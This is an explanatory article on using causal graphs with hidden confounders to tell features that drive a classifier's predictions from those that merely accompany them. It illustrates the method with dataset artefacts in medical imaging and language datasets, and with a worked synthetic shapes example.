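# Telling the causes of a classifier's predictions from features that merely accompany them, using causal graphs that allow for hidden confounders

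## What it means for a feature to drive a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph, a scan or a passage of text. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples and store it in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. People who want to know why a classifier labels things as it does therefore often collect many inputs, note the properties they can name in each one, and look at which properties go with which outputs. But a property can go with an output because the classifier responds to it, or only because it tends to occur alongside something else that the classifier responds to. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) proposed telling these cases apart with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. The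 type of graph they used allows for causes nobody measured.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in them. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of each X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens often had a look specific to one hospital. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of its X-rays, while the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center recorded it in 1.2%. A network that does well on X-rays pooled from these two hospitals will predict pneumonia far more often at Mount Sinai, so its positive predictions will be correlated with Mount Sinai's style of token whether or not it uses the token to make them.

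### Three questions about one token

The raw input X is what the classifier receives, here the pixels. An interpretable feature Z is a property that people can name and annotate, such as "fluid in the lung" or "token in the corner". The true label Y is whether the patient has pneumonia, and the prediction Ŷ is the classifier's output.

About any feature one can ask whether it causes the true label, whether it is associated with the label in this dataset, and whether the classifier's output depends on it. People run these together constantly, and the token shows why they shouldn't. A piece of metal gives nobody pneumonia, so it does not cause the label. It is associated with the label all the same, through the hospital, and strongly: Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled films by hospital alone, without looking at a single image, and reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random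 film with pneumonia ranks above a random film without it; guessing gives 0.5.)

It is much harder to say whether the network's output depends on the token. Zech and colleagues did show that some trace of the hospital influenced their networks' predictions. They built training sets in which 5% of films overall showed pneumonia, and varied only how those cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals. With nearly all cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on such films but only 0.641 on films from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. Nobody, however, painted out the token and ran the pneumonia network again. The evidence for the token comes from a different network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital and whose heat maps highlighted the token. Even there the token wasn't necessary, since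 on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A feature is a *driver* of the prediction if intervening to change it would change the prediction. It is a *bystander* if it is associated with the prediction but changing it would have no effect on the prediction. A driver need not make clinical sense (the token is an example, if the network does use it), and a real cause of pneumonia is not a driver if it leaves nothing on the film for the network to detect. A driver can also be a consequence of the condition. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a network could learn to detect the tubes without learning to detect the collapse itself.

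### Setting a value and seeing it

The output depends on the token if changing the token would change the output, but this test works only for a certain kind of change. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, illustrates it with a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, so a low needle is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't make a storm more likely. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, meaning a change from outside that overrides the variable's usual causes and can affect the outcome only through that variable.

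The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the distinction its standard notation. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm when the needle happens to be low, which is higher than the ordinary rate of storms. P(storm | do(needle = low)) is the probability when someone has set the needle low, and it equals the ordinary rate.

The *average causal effect* of a feature is the difference in the average outcome between two settings. For a token T that is present (1) or absent (0), and a prediction coded 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, it is

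E[Ŷ | do(T = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(T = 0)].

If putting the token on every film gave 30% positive predictions and removing it from every film gave 25%, the effect would be five percentage points.

In a *causal graph*, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. The barometer's graph is needle ← pressure → storm. An effect is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, since a more detailed graph could always add a step in between. Intervening on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it and leaves all the others alone. Pushing the needle therefore deletes the arrow from pressure to the needle, which breaks the needle's link with the storm.

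### Common causes and common effects

In an invented example, two hospitals contribute 1,000 films each. Hospital A's technicians use a certain token on 80% of films, and Hospital B's use it on 10%. The network's predictions depend on the grain of the image, which differs between the hospitals' scanners, and not on the token. It predicts pneumonia on 40% of A's films and 10% of B's.

| | Films with token | Predicted positive | Films without token | Predicted positive |
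|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Both | 900 | 330 (36.7%) | 1,100 | 170 (15.5%) |

In the pooled row, the rate of positive predictions is 21 points higher for films with the token, but within each hospital the rate is the same with or without it. The hospital is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, and here it produces the entire association between the token and the prediction. Once the hospital is known, the token carries no further information about the prediction, so the two are *conditionally independent* given the hospital. If the token is put on all 2,000 films, the network still flags 400 at A and 100 at B, or 25%. If it is taken off all of them, the network again flags 25%. The token's average causal effect is therefore zero, which makes it a bystander.

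An auditor who never recorded the hospital would have only the bottom row, which a network that did respond to the token could also produce. The hospital would then be a *hidden confounder*, an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. The true label can also be a hidden confounder. In an example from Sani and colleagues, a disease produces two findings, Z₁ and Z₂, and only Z₁ has a causal path through the pixels to the prediction. Z₂ will likely still be associated with the prediction, because the disease causes both findings.

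Conditioning on every available variable can mislead, because some variables may be common effects of others. Suppose that among 1,000 patients 20% have fluid in the lung and 20% have a nodule, a small round spot, and that the two occur independently. Then 40 patients have both, 160 have only fluid, 160 have only a nodule and 640 have neither. Now suppose a research archive keeps only films that show at least one of the two. Of the 200 archived films with a nodule, 40 show fluid, which is still 20%. All 160 archived films without a nodule show fluid, because they would otherwise have been excluded. Inclusion in the archive is a *collider*, a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it has created a strong negative association between two independent findings. If a network responded to fluid and ignored nodules, an auditor working from this archive would find that nodules go with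 negative predictions. Nothing in the archive itself would look wrong. Researchers can condition on a variable unintentionally through their choice of sample, as well as by splitting the data into groups or adding a control variable to a regression.

Two effects of a common cause start out associated and become independent when one conditions on the cause, whereas two causes of a common effect can start out independent and become associated when one conditions on the effect. Patterns in observed data can therefore help determine which way the arrows run, but they don't always settle it. Woodward points out that a common cause (token ← hospital → prediction) and a chain (token → hospital → prediction) imply exactly the same independences. Common sense rules out the chain here, because a token cannot cause a hospital. It may not settle the direction between two findings on a lung film, and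 the data then leave that direction partly undecided.

### Difference-making as the standard

Sani and colleagues judge explanations of predictions by Woodward's standard, that an explanation should answer questions about what would have been different. A factor helps to explain an outcome if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on the factor changes the distribution of the outcome. Older philosophical accounts, which treated explanation as deduction from laws or as a matter of probabilities, had trouble with direction and relevance. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, although one can calculate either from the other. Similarly, the fact that nobody watered a rock doesn't explain why it is not alive, because watering it would have made no difference.

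*Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for an intervention, which apply quite directly to an audit that retouches X-rays. First, the retoucher alone must determine whether the token is there, regardless of the hospital's habits. Second, the retouching must not affect the prediction by another route, as it would if erasing the token left a smear and the network reacted to the smear. Third, whatever leads the retoucher to pick a film must not affect the prediction separately, which rules out erasing tokens only from the films of healthy patients. Fourth, the other causes of the prediction must keep their values, except any that lie between the token and the prediction.

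A long-standing objection is that this account is circular, because every one of these conditions already uses the idea of a cause. Woodward grants that the account cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but denies that the circularity is vicious. That seems right for auditing, because the retoucher needs to know how the edit works but doesn't need to know beforehand whether the token affects the prediction.

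However, it is ambiguous which other variables should stay fixed during an intervention. Woodward distinguishes a *total* cause, which changes the outcome when one intervenes on it alone, from a *direct* cause, which changes the outcome when further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. His example is the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill has no total effect but is still a direct cause. The same ambiguity arises with image features. Suppose an enlarged heart leads to fluid around the lungs. Changing the patient's heart and letting the fluid change in response (changing the scene) is a different experiment from redrawing the heart on the film and leaving the fluid as it was (editing the input), and a feature may affect the prediction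 in only one of them.

Claims about drivers also concern kinds of features across many inputs. They are like "aspirin relieves headaches" rather than "the aspirin Jones took this morning relieved his headache", which is about a single event. Sani and colleagues choose the general type of claim, so they aim to explain how Ŷ varies across the population of films rather than why film 4,017 came out positive. A driver may make no difference on a particular film, perhaps because the lung is so plainly diseased that the output would be positive anyway. A feature can also be a cause even if its average effect is zero. If the token pushed predictions up on portable scans and down on all others, the two effects could cancel out, but Woodward's definition would still count the token as a cause because it requires only that changing the token change the prediction under some values of the other variables.

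### Correlations, regression weights and saliency maps

None of the usual summaries of a classifier's behaviour was built to meet this standard. A correlation is symmetric, and it can be the same for a feature that drives the prediction as for one that merely accompanies it. A regression adjusts for the other features it includes, but its weights can still reflect influences that were left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with algebra that can be applied to the X-ray case. Let H stand for the hospital and let the token follow T = aH + U, where U collects every unlisted influence on it. Let the network's score be bH + cT + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a score of (b + ac)H + (cU + V), with no token in it. Both versions fit the observed data equally well, and a regression of the score on hospital and token returns the weight c for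 the token either way. Yet changing the token by one unit moves the score by c in the first version and has no effect in the second, where U is a hidden confounder that affects the token and the score separately. No number of further observations of H, T and the score would reveal it.

Saliency maps, which colour the pixels that contributed most to the output for one image, have a different problem. Some are made by altering pixels and recording how the output changes, which is a sort of intervention, but on pixels rather than features. Altering one background pixel usually changes nothing, even where a different background would change the label. Two features can also occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights a bird's wing doesn't show whether the wing's shape or its pattern mattered. Zech and colleagues, whose own heat maps highlighted the token, called such methods inexact.

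## Dataset artefacts that have misled classifiers

The token that identifies a hospital's X-rays is a *dataset artefact*, a regularity that comes from how people collected or labelled the data rather than from the task. An auditor can't test every property of an X-ray or a text, so it helps to know where artefacts have appeared before. Most of the well-documented ones arose in one of four ways.

| Source of the association | Suspects in the input | What the records often leave out |
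|---|---|---|
| Collection at several sites | Side markers, image grain, printed text, inverted greys | Hospital, department, scanner |
| Treatment or diagnosis | Chest drains, pen marks on skin | How advanced the disease was |
| Cases and controls from different archives | Cropping, arrows, posture, age | The archive each input came from |
| Annotators' habits | Negations, words repeated between sentences | The instruction the annotator was following |

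The studies behind this list differ in what they establish. A table of counts can show that an artefact predicts the label. If a second network can learn to recover the artefact from the input, the artefact is *decodable*, meaning the classifier under audit could have learned to use it. Neither result shows that the classifier did use it, and several of the studies do not establish this.

### Hospitals, departments and scanners

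In films pooled from several hospitals, the hospital is the confounder, as it was for the token. One arrow runs from the hospital to the label, because hospitals treat different patients, and another runs to the film's appearance, because they use different equipment. Both links were strong in the data of Zech and colleagues. Their network for identifying the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the test films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The hospital also affected the label because the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted a film as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

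Their pneumonia network, trained on both hospitals, reached an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test films but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Given the two hospitals' rates of pneumonia, nearly three-quarters of the pairs behind the pooled figure consist of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it, and a network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. This is suspicious but not conclusive, since unstable inpatients may also have more conspicuous pneumonia. The experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals is better evidence, and it worked in both directions. Moving nearly all the cases to NIH raised the AUC on films from these two hospitals from 0.739 to 0.849, while on films from Indiana the same network scored 0.683. (Only 39 of the Indiana films showed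 pneumonia, so the last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.78.)

The problem also arises within a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable films taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with inverted greys, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images. The department therefore predicts pneumonia and can be identified from the films, but nobody tested whether the pneumonia network used it.

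*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing whether a classifier uses such features, though for a different diagnosis. The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. For each X-ray, it recorded five facts about the patient, such as age and any recent fall, and fourteen about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner and the urgency of the order. The likely confounder is the patient's condition on arrival, which is related to the chance of a fracture and also influences where staff send the patient, and hence which scanner they use. All nineteen facts could be predicted from the image to some extent, and the scanner model could be predicted perfectly (AUC 1.00). Facts about the hospital's handling predicted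 fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, whereas the network that received the image reached 0.78.

Badgeley and colleagues then chose test films so that patients with and without fractures resembled each other. They kept all 207 test films with fractures and selected about as many without. The AUC was 0.77 when they selected at random and 0.76 when they matched for age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they matched on all five patient facts, and to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing, when they also matched on the hospital's handling. The fractures were still on the films, so a network that detected fractures should have kept most of its score. This network's predictions must have depended on something that accompanied the matched facts. The test can't show which one, because it balanced them together.

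Their classifier was rather crude, however. It summarised each film in ten numbers, derived from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. Such a summary could easily lose a thin fracture line but keep information about the scanner. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to a fracture network that Gale and colleagues had trained in Australia, the AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer recorded facts to match on. That network had about twice as many training films and worked at a much higher resolution. It also cropped each film to the hip joint first, so markers in the corners couldn't affect its predictions.

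### Traces of treatment and diagnosis

Chest drains are a visible trace of treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so the causal arrow runs from the disease to the drain. Because the association appears wherever doctors treat the condition, testing a classifier at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on drains. Zech and colleagues pointed out that such a classifier could miss patients in the emergency department whose collapsed lung nobody has treated yet. The pen marks that doctors make on skin near a suspicious mole are a similar trace.

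If the auditor's variables don't include the true diagnosis, it is a hidden confounder, and even a classifier that responds only to the collapse will give higher scores, on average, to films with drains. The size of the collapse could also be a hidden confounder. A large collapse is easier to see and presumably more likely to need a drain, so drains could accompany higher scores even among patients who all have the disease.

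Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had an AUC of 0.94 on NIH films with chest drains and 0.77 on films without. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), using CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays. Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled films until they had 300 that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain. The researchers trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert films and tested them on 300 negative and 300 positive films, varying how many of the positive films had drains. With the largest training sets, the AUC was 0.85 when all the positive films had drains and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider when the same networks were tested on NIH films, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66.

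Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that networks memorise drains as *shortcuts*, meaning unintended cues that a classifier relies on. Their results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. None of the negative films in their tests had a drain, and the positive films with drains came from different cases than the positive films without. If the patients with drains had larger collapses, a network that ignored drains could produce the same gap.

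The missing comparison is with patients who have a drain but no visible collapse. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) includes films of such patients. Its training data are deliberately skewed, with a drain in 75% of the positive films, but its test sets contain equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease. In the test sets, the drain therefore carries no information about the label, so a classifier that relies on it will make more mistakes.

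Not every classifier shows the gap. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) reports comparable performance with and without drains for a system that first outlines the lungs and then looks for a collapse, partly by examining the most suspicious patches separately.

### Cases from one archive, controls from another

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic there were few X-rays of infected patients, so many researchers combined a small collection of positive films with a large collection of negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its 408 positive films came from a public repository of images from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative films came from the NIH.

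Selection created the association between archive and disease. A film could enter the dataset only if it was positive and came from the repository, or was negative and came from the NIH. Inclusion in the dataset is therefore a collider, and conditioning on it made archive and disease perfectly associated. The archive is also a common cause of the features that differ between the collections, including the style of the side markers, the arrows that authors had drawn on their figures and the height of the patients' shoulders. An auditor who hadn't recorded the archive would find all of these features associated with each other and with the prediction, whichever of them the network used.

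DeGrave and his co-authors call this *worst-case confounding*. Some training methods are meant to stop a network from using the source of its data, but here a network that used none of the differences between the archives could not detect the disease. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, quotes Janizek as saying that such methods work only when the association is less severe.

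The networks did well on new films from the same two archives but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The loss persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Networks trained instead on the Spanish films, where cases and controls came from the same region, also did poorly on outside data. A drop like this suggests that a network relied on a feature that doesn't carry over to other hospitals, but it doesn't identify that feature.

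Swapping the side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a negative chest X-ray raised the odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned to the negative film about a millionfold, and lowered the odds for the positive film by a factor of about 280. Of 1,000 control swaps using random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film into the top corners, where they tend to be on positive films, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that the network's output depends on the markers and the shoulder position, although the figures describe individual films and not an average effect over a population.

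Good performance in Spain wouldn't have ruled out reliance on artefacts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that, on films from new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either feature was correlated with the disease at those hospitals too, a classifier could rely on it and still pass the external test.

Other COVID-19 datasets let a network do well simply by telling adults from children. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, most published studies took their non-COVID films from a collection of children aged one to five. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove the known artefacts, including the age difference, and to crop every film to the lungs. The networks still used differences between the sources, so cropping doesn't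 reliably solve the problem. The researchers consider two hidden confounders plausible. Sicker patients may lie down for the film while others stand, and a hospital may reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward, which would leave that machine's signature on every positive film.

### Habits of annotators

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For MNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label. A quick way to contradict "She visits her sister every week" is to write "She never visits her sister".

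The label comes before the text here, because the worker knows which label to aim for. Arrows run from the requested label to both the word "never" and the meaning of the sentence. If an auditor leaves the label out of the graph, it is a hidden confounder, as the diagnosis was with chest drains. A classifier that correctly works out the meaning will predict "contradiction" more often when "never" appears, even if the word itself has no effect on the prediction.

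Researchers have known about such habits since at least 2018, when Gururangan and colleagues described them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. If a third of the pairs without it were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. They add that this number doesn't show whether BERT, a 2018 language model they trained on MNLI, relies on the word.

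One can also train a new classifier on the second sentence alone. The label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate, so if this classifier beats guessing, the workers must have left clues in the second sentence. But a classifier that receives both sentences may or may not use those clues.

Word overlap may also mislead classifiers, since a sentence that follows from another often reuses its words. A classifier that relied on overlap would judge that "The dog chased the postman" implies "The postman chased the dog". McCoy and colleagues (2019) built a test set called HANS from sentence pairs in which overlap is a poor guide to the answer. Failure on these pairs is evidence about the classifier as well as the dataset. It suggests that the classifier relies on overlap, though a classifier might also fail because it handles word order badly.

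### Foundation models and automatic judges

Most of these results date from 2018 to 2022 and concern networks trained for a narrow task. Medical imaging has since moved towards *foundation models*, which learn general-purpose features from large collections and are then adapted to particular diagnoses. The artefacts are still in the data, and there is some direct evidence that the newer models respond to them, but much of the evidence presented for reliance again shows only association.

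MedCLIP is a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, including data from CheXpert. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) left its image network unchanged and trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal features at 17 successive points. For collapsed lungs, the last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on NIH films with drains and 0.812 on films without. They see signs of shortcut learning in MedCLIP, and cite work by Sourget and colleagues in which six models of the same family also did better on films with drains.

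But the gap is weaker evidence of reliance on drains than it looks. Each group contained films with and without a collapsed lung, unlike the tests on CheXpert, where only positive films had drains. If every film in a group has a drain, recognising drains can't help a probe rank the positive films above the negative ones. Among patients with no collapsed lung, higher scores for films with drains than for films without them would be better evidence. Pedersen and colleagues also found that the probes became more confident in the later layers, where earlier work had located the effect of small artificial marks, but confidence rose there for positive films without drains too. Software had assigned the drain labels for the negative films, and the label "no drain" was wrong in three of the five films that the researchers inspected.

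*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that a model's features can reveal the scanner or hospital an image came from without the model's predictions relying on either. One of its examples is UNI, a foundation model for microscope images of tissue. When Zhang (2026) filtered hospital information out of UNI's features, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for predicting the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the hospital information was evidently not needed to predict the disease, but a classifier trained on the unfiltered features might still have used it.

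A second experiment in the review gives clearer evidence because the researchers digitised the same specimens on different scanners. They used a foundation model called Phikon to predict the status of EGFR, a gene involved in some cancers. On their measure, predictions for the same tissue varied across scanners by 0.389. After they trained the features to agree across scanners, the variation fell to 0.121 and the AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.768. The scanner was therefore one cause of the original predictions.

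*RoentMod* (2025) reports that experiments with edited chest X-rays indicate shortcut use in models that detect many findings at once, and suggests that this is partly due to how such models learn. If two findings often occur together in the training data, a model can use one to predict the other. An auditor who looked only for markers and tubes would miss this shortcut because it relies on a real medical finding.

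The annotator problem also arises with language models. Developers train *reward models* to score a language model's answers, using records of which answers people preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava found surface patterns that accompany the preferred answers in RewardBench2, a dataset for evaluating reward models. They applied only the statistical part of their method to this dataset, so it is still unknown whether these patterns cause any reward model to give higher scores.

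## Modelling the hidden common causes of features and predictions

In each artefact case, the hidden confounder was a hospital, a diagnosis, an archive or the instruction an annotator was following. Sani and colleagues describe most such cases with a single model of where features come from, how they enter the raw input and what the classifier does with them. The model shows why an auditor who works with named features has to allow for hidden confounders, even though none exist between a classifier's output and its complete inputs.

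### From label to prediction

The model has four layers. First comes the true label Y, which has no causes within the model. The label can cause interpretable features, and features can cause one another. The features, with some random noise, determine the raw input X, and the classifier computes the prediction Ŷ from X alone. On a chest X-ray, for instance, pneumonia fills part of the lung with fluid, the fluid shows up as pale pixels, and the network computes its output from the pixels. In symbols:

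- Y ~ P (the label follows some probability distribution)
- Zᵢ = gᵢ(causes of Zᵢ among Y and the other features, εᵢ)
- Xⱼ = hⱼ(causes of Xⱼ among the features, νⱼ)
- Ŷ = f(X)

The noise terms εᵢ and νⱼ are all assumed to be independent of one another. The auditor records only some of the features, and any unrecorded feature can be a hidden confounder.

Because the noise terms are independent, the full list of features has to be much longer than anyone would write down. A scanner's grain or the lighting in a photograph affects thousands of pixels at once, so in this model it has to be a feature rather than noise, even if nobody named it.

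The model fits the MNLI sentences and the chest drains well, because in both cases the label comes first. It fits hospitals less well, because they influence the label and the model allows no arrow into the label. This probably does little harm, since Sani and colleagues leave the label out of the graphs they learn and assume only that a prediction doesn't cause the features of its own input. The model fits the COVID-19 films from two archives even less well, because it doesn't represent how the films were selected. Sani and colleagues mention edge types for selection bias but leave them out.

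The direction of the arrow between features and pixels also matters. In another version of the paper, each feature is a function of the pixels, so "fluid in the lung" summarises the picture instead of describing the patient. An auditor could then ask what happens if someone alters the picture, but not what happens if a doctor drains the lung. The auditor can ask both questions if the features come before the pixels.

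### A classifier and its complete inputs

In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2025) give the example of a program that predicts a patient's symptom from the age, disease and prescription in a record. In an ordinary causal graph of these four variables, changing the prescription might have no effect on the symptom, but the *predicted* symptom may well depend on the prescription because the program uses that entry. Chen and Bhatia therefore draw a separate graph for the prediction, in which the program is the mechanism that produces the predicted symptom.

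They call this a *predictive graph*. The only edge it allows between an input and the prediction is an arrow from the input to the prediction. An arrow the other way would mean that the output altered the record it came from. A hidden confounder would have to affect the prediction without going through the inputs, which is impossible when the program computes its output from the inputs alone. The inputs can still share hidden causes, as age and disease might. Sani and colleagues make the same point about pixels, arguing that nothing confounds X and Ŷ because Ŷ is a function of X.

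Chen and Bhatia apply Woodward's notion of a *direct cause*, defined with every other variable held fixed, to the program's complete inputs. Finding such causes normally requires experiments, but in a predictive graph an auditor can find them from records alone, by checking whether an input and the prediction are still dependent given all the other inputs. Chen and Bhatia prove that this test is exact if every combination of input values has a nonzero probability.

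That condition is hard to meet. If each hospital owned one model of scanner, the scanner would never vary within a hospital, and the test couldn't separate the two. The test also needs a lot of data. An auditor who had to hold 100 yes-or-no inputs fixed would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ records to cover every combination.

Chen and Bhatia therefore look for assumptions that allow smaller tests. Under one of them, *weak faithfulness*, the prediction remains dependent on each direct cause no matter which other inputs one conditions on. An auditor can then rule out an input as a direct cause once conditioning on a small set of other inputs makes it independent of the prediction. The assumption fails, for example, when a program outputs 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Both coins are direct causes, but neither alone carries any information about the output.

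None of this helps much with an image classifier. Its complete inputs are pixels, but the auditor wants to reason about features, and a list of named features is almost never complete.

### The shapes example

Sani and colleagues built a small artificial case in which the right answers are known. A computer draws black-and-white images containing circles (C), vertical bars (V), horizontal bars (H) and triangles (T), alone or in combination, with random noise in the pixels. Each image has a label Y, which is 1 in 40% of images. A circle appears in 25% of images, regardless of anything else. The other shapes appear with these probabilities:

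- P(V = 1) = expit(−1.13 + 2.3Y)
- P(H = 1) = expit(−2.64 + 3.112V + 1.5974Y)
- P(T = 1) = expit(−2 + 1.3C + 2.2H)

The function expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A vertical bar, for instance, appears in 24% of images with label 0 and 76% of images with label 1. The probability of a horizontal bar depends on both the label and the vertical bar:

| | Without a vertical bar | With a vertical bar |
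|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 7% | 62% |
| Label 1 | 26% | 89% |

The arrows therefore run from the label to both bars, from the vertical bar to the horizontal bar, and from the horizontal bar and the circle to the triangle.

The classifier first uses a neural network to detect the four shapes, then a logistic regression (a weighted sum) to predict the label from those detections. Sani and colleagues trained the detector on images in which a separate coin flip decided whether each shape appeared, so a triangle was no evidence of a bar. On 500 test images, the detector was right about every circle and vertical bar, 99.6% of horizontal bars and 97.8% of triangles.

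The regression outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above zero. The 2025 version of the paper by Sani and colleagues lists the weights: 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar, 0.09 for a circle and 0.07 for a triangle, added to a starting value of −1.83. With both bars the sum is at least 1.01. With only one bar it stays below zero, even if a circle and a triangle are also present. The output is therefore 1 when both bars are present and 0 otherwise, apart from the detector's rare mistakes.

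The coefficients imply that both bars appear in 67.8% of images with label 1 and 15.0% of images with label 0, so this rule should be right 78.1% of the time. This is close to the 77.89% that Sani and colleagues report on 20,000 images. No rule based on the shapes could do better than 78.1%, because the label is only loosely related to them.

The triangle doesn't affect the regression's yes-or-no output, but it does affect the predicted probability, which rises from 73% to 75% when a triangle appears alongside two bars. An auditor who studied the probability would have to count the triangle as a cause, though a very weak one.

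### What goes wrong when a driver is missing

Among 10,000 images, we would expect 3,573 to contain a triangle, and the classifier to output 1 for 2,228 of those (62%). It would output 1 for 1,384 of the 6,427 images without a triangle (22%). This 40-point gap exists because horizontal bars make triangles more likely and also help cause the classifier to output 1. The triangle itself has no effect on the output, so drawing one on every image, or erasing every one, would leave the bars unchanged and the share of images with an output of 1 at 36%.

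Sani and colleagues write that the shapes other than the bars are highly correlated with the prediction. That is true of the triangle but not of the circle, since the output is 1 for 36% of images with a circle and 36% of images without one.

If an auditor records all four shapes, Chen and Bhatia's test correctly shows that the triangle isn't a direct cause of the output. Fixing C, V and H also fixes the output, so the triangle carries no further information about it. The label influences both bars, but leaving it out of the records doesn't change the result because it affects the output only through them.

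Now suppose the auditor never thought of horizontal bars. Among images with a vertical bar and no circle, the output is 1 for 95% of those with a triangle and 67% of those without. If there is also a circle, the figures are 91% and 52%. The test now wrongly identifies the triangle as a direct cause, and more data would only make the mistake look more certain. The horizontal bar is now a hidden confounder of the triangle and the prediction, and conditioning on the circle and the vertical bar can't remove its influence.

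An unrecorded variable distorts the comparison only if it affects the prediction by a route that avoids the recorded features and is also related to one of those features. The second condition is also usually met, since features of the same image tend to share causes. In a medical image, the disease alone relates most of the findings to one another. An auditor who was sure of having listed every cause of the predictions could ignore hidden confounders, but would already know most of what the audit is meant to find out.

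### Changing the scene and editing the input

The vertical bar affects the output, but its effect depends on what else changes with it. Among images that contain a vertical bar, 80% get an output of 1. This is an association, and it overestimates both kinds of effect because 68% of these images have label 1, compared with 40% of all images, and that label makes horizontal bars more likely.

*Changing the scene* means that anything the feature causes can change too. Here the computer would draw a vertical bar in every image and then apply the usual rule for adding a horizontal bar. The vertical bar makes a horizontal one more likely. The label's distribution stays the same, so the share of images with both bars is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 89%, or 72%.

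*Editing the input* holds every other feature fixed. If someone draws a vertical bar on every finished image, the output is 1 for the 42% of images that already had a horizontal bar. Without a vertical bar the output is always 0, so the effects are 72 and 42 percentage points respectively.

The table below gives the corresponding figures for all four shapes, calculated from the coefficients. Each cell gives the share of images with an output of 1, first when the shape is present and then when it is absent.

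| Shape | As observed | Changing the scene | Editing the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 80%, 0% | 72%, 0% | 42%, 0% |
| Horizontal bar | 87%, 0% | 45%, 0% | 45%, 0% |
| Triangle | 62%, 22% | 36%, 36% | 36%, 36% |
| Circle | 36%, 36% | 36%, 36% | 36%, 36% |

For the horizontal bar, the two interventions agree because the only shape it affects is the triangle, which the classifier ignores.

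The size of an editing effect also depends on which images one edits. Erasing the vertical bar from images that contain one changes the output in 80% of them. Adding it to images that lack one changes the output in only 10%, because few of those images have a horizontal bar. The 42-point effect is an average over all images. Someone who only added bars might conclude that the vertical bar has little effect on the output.

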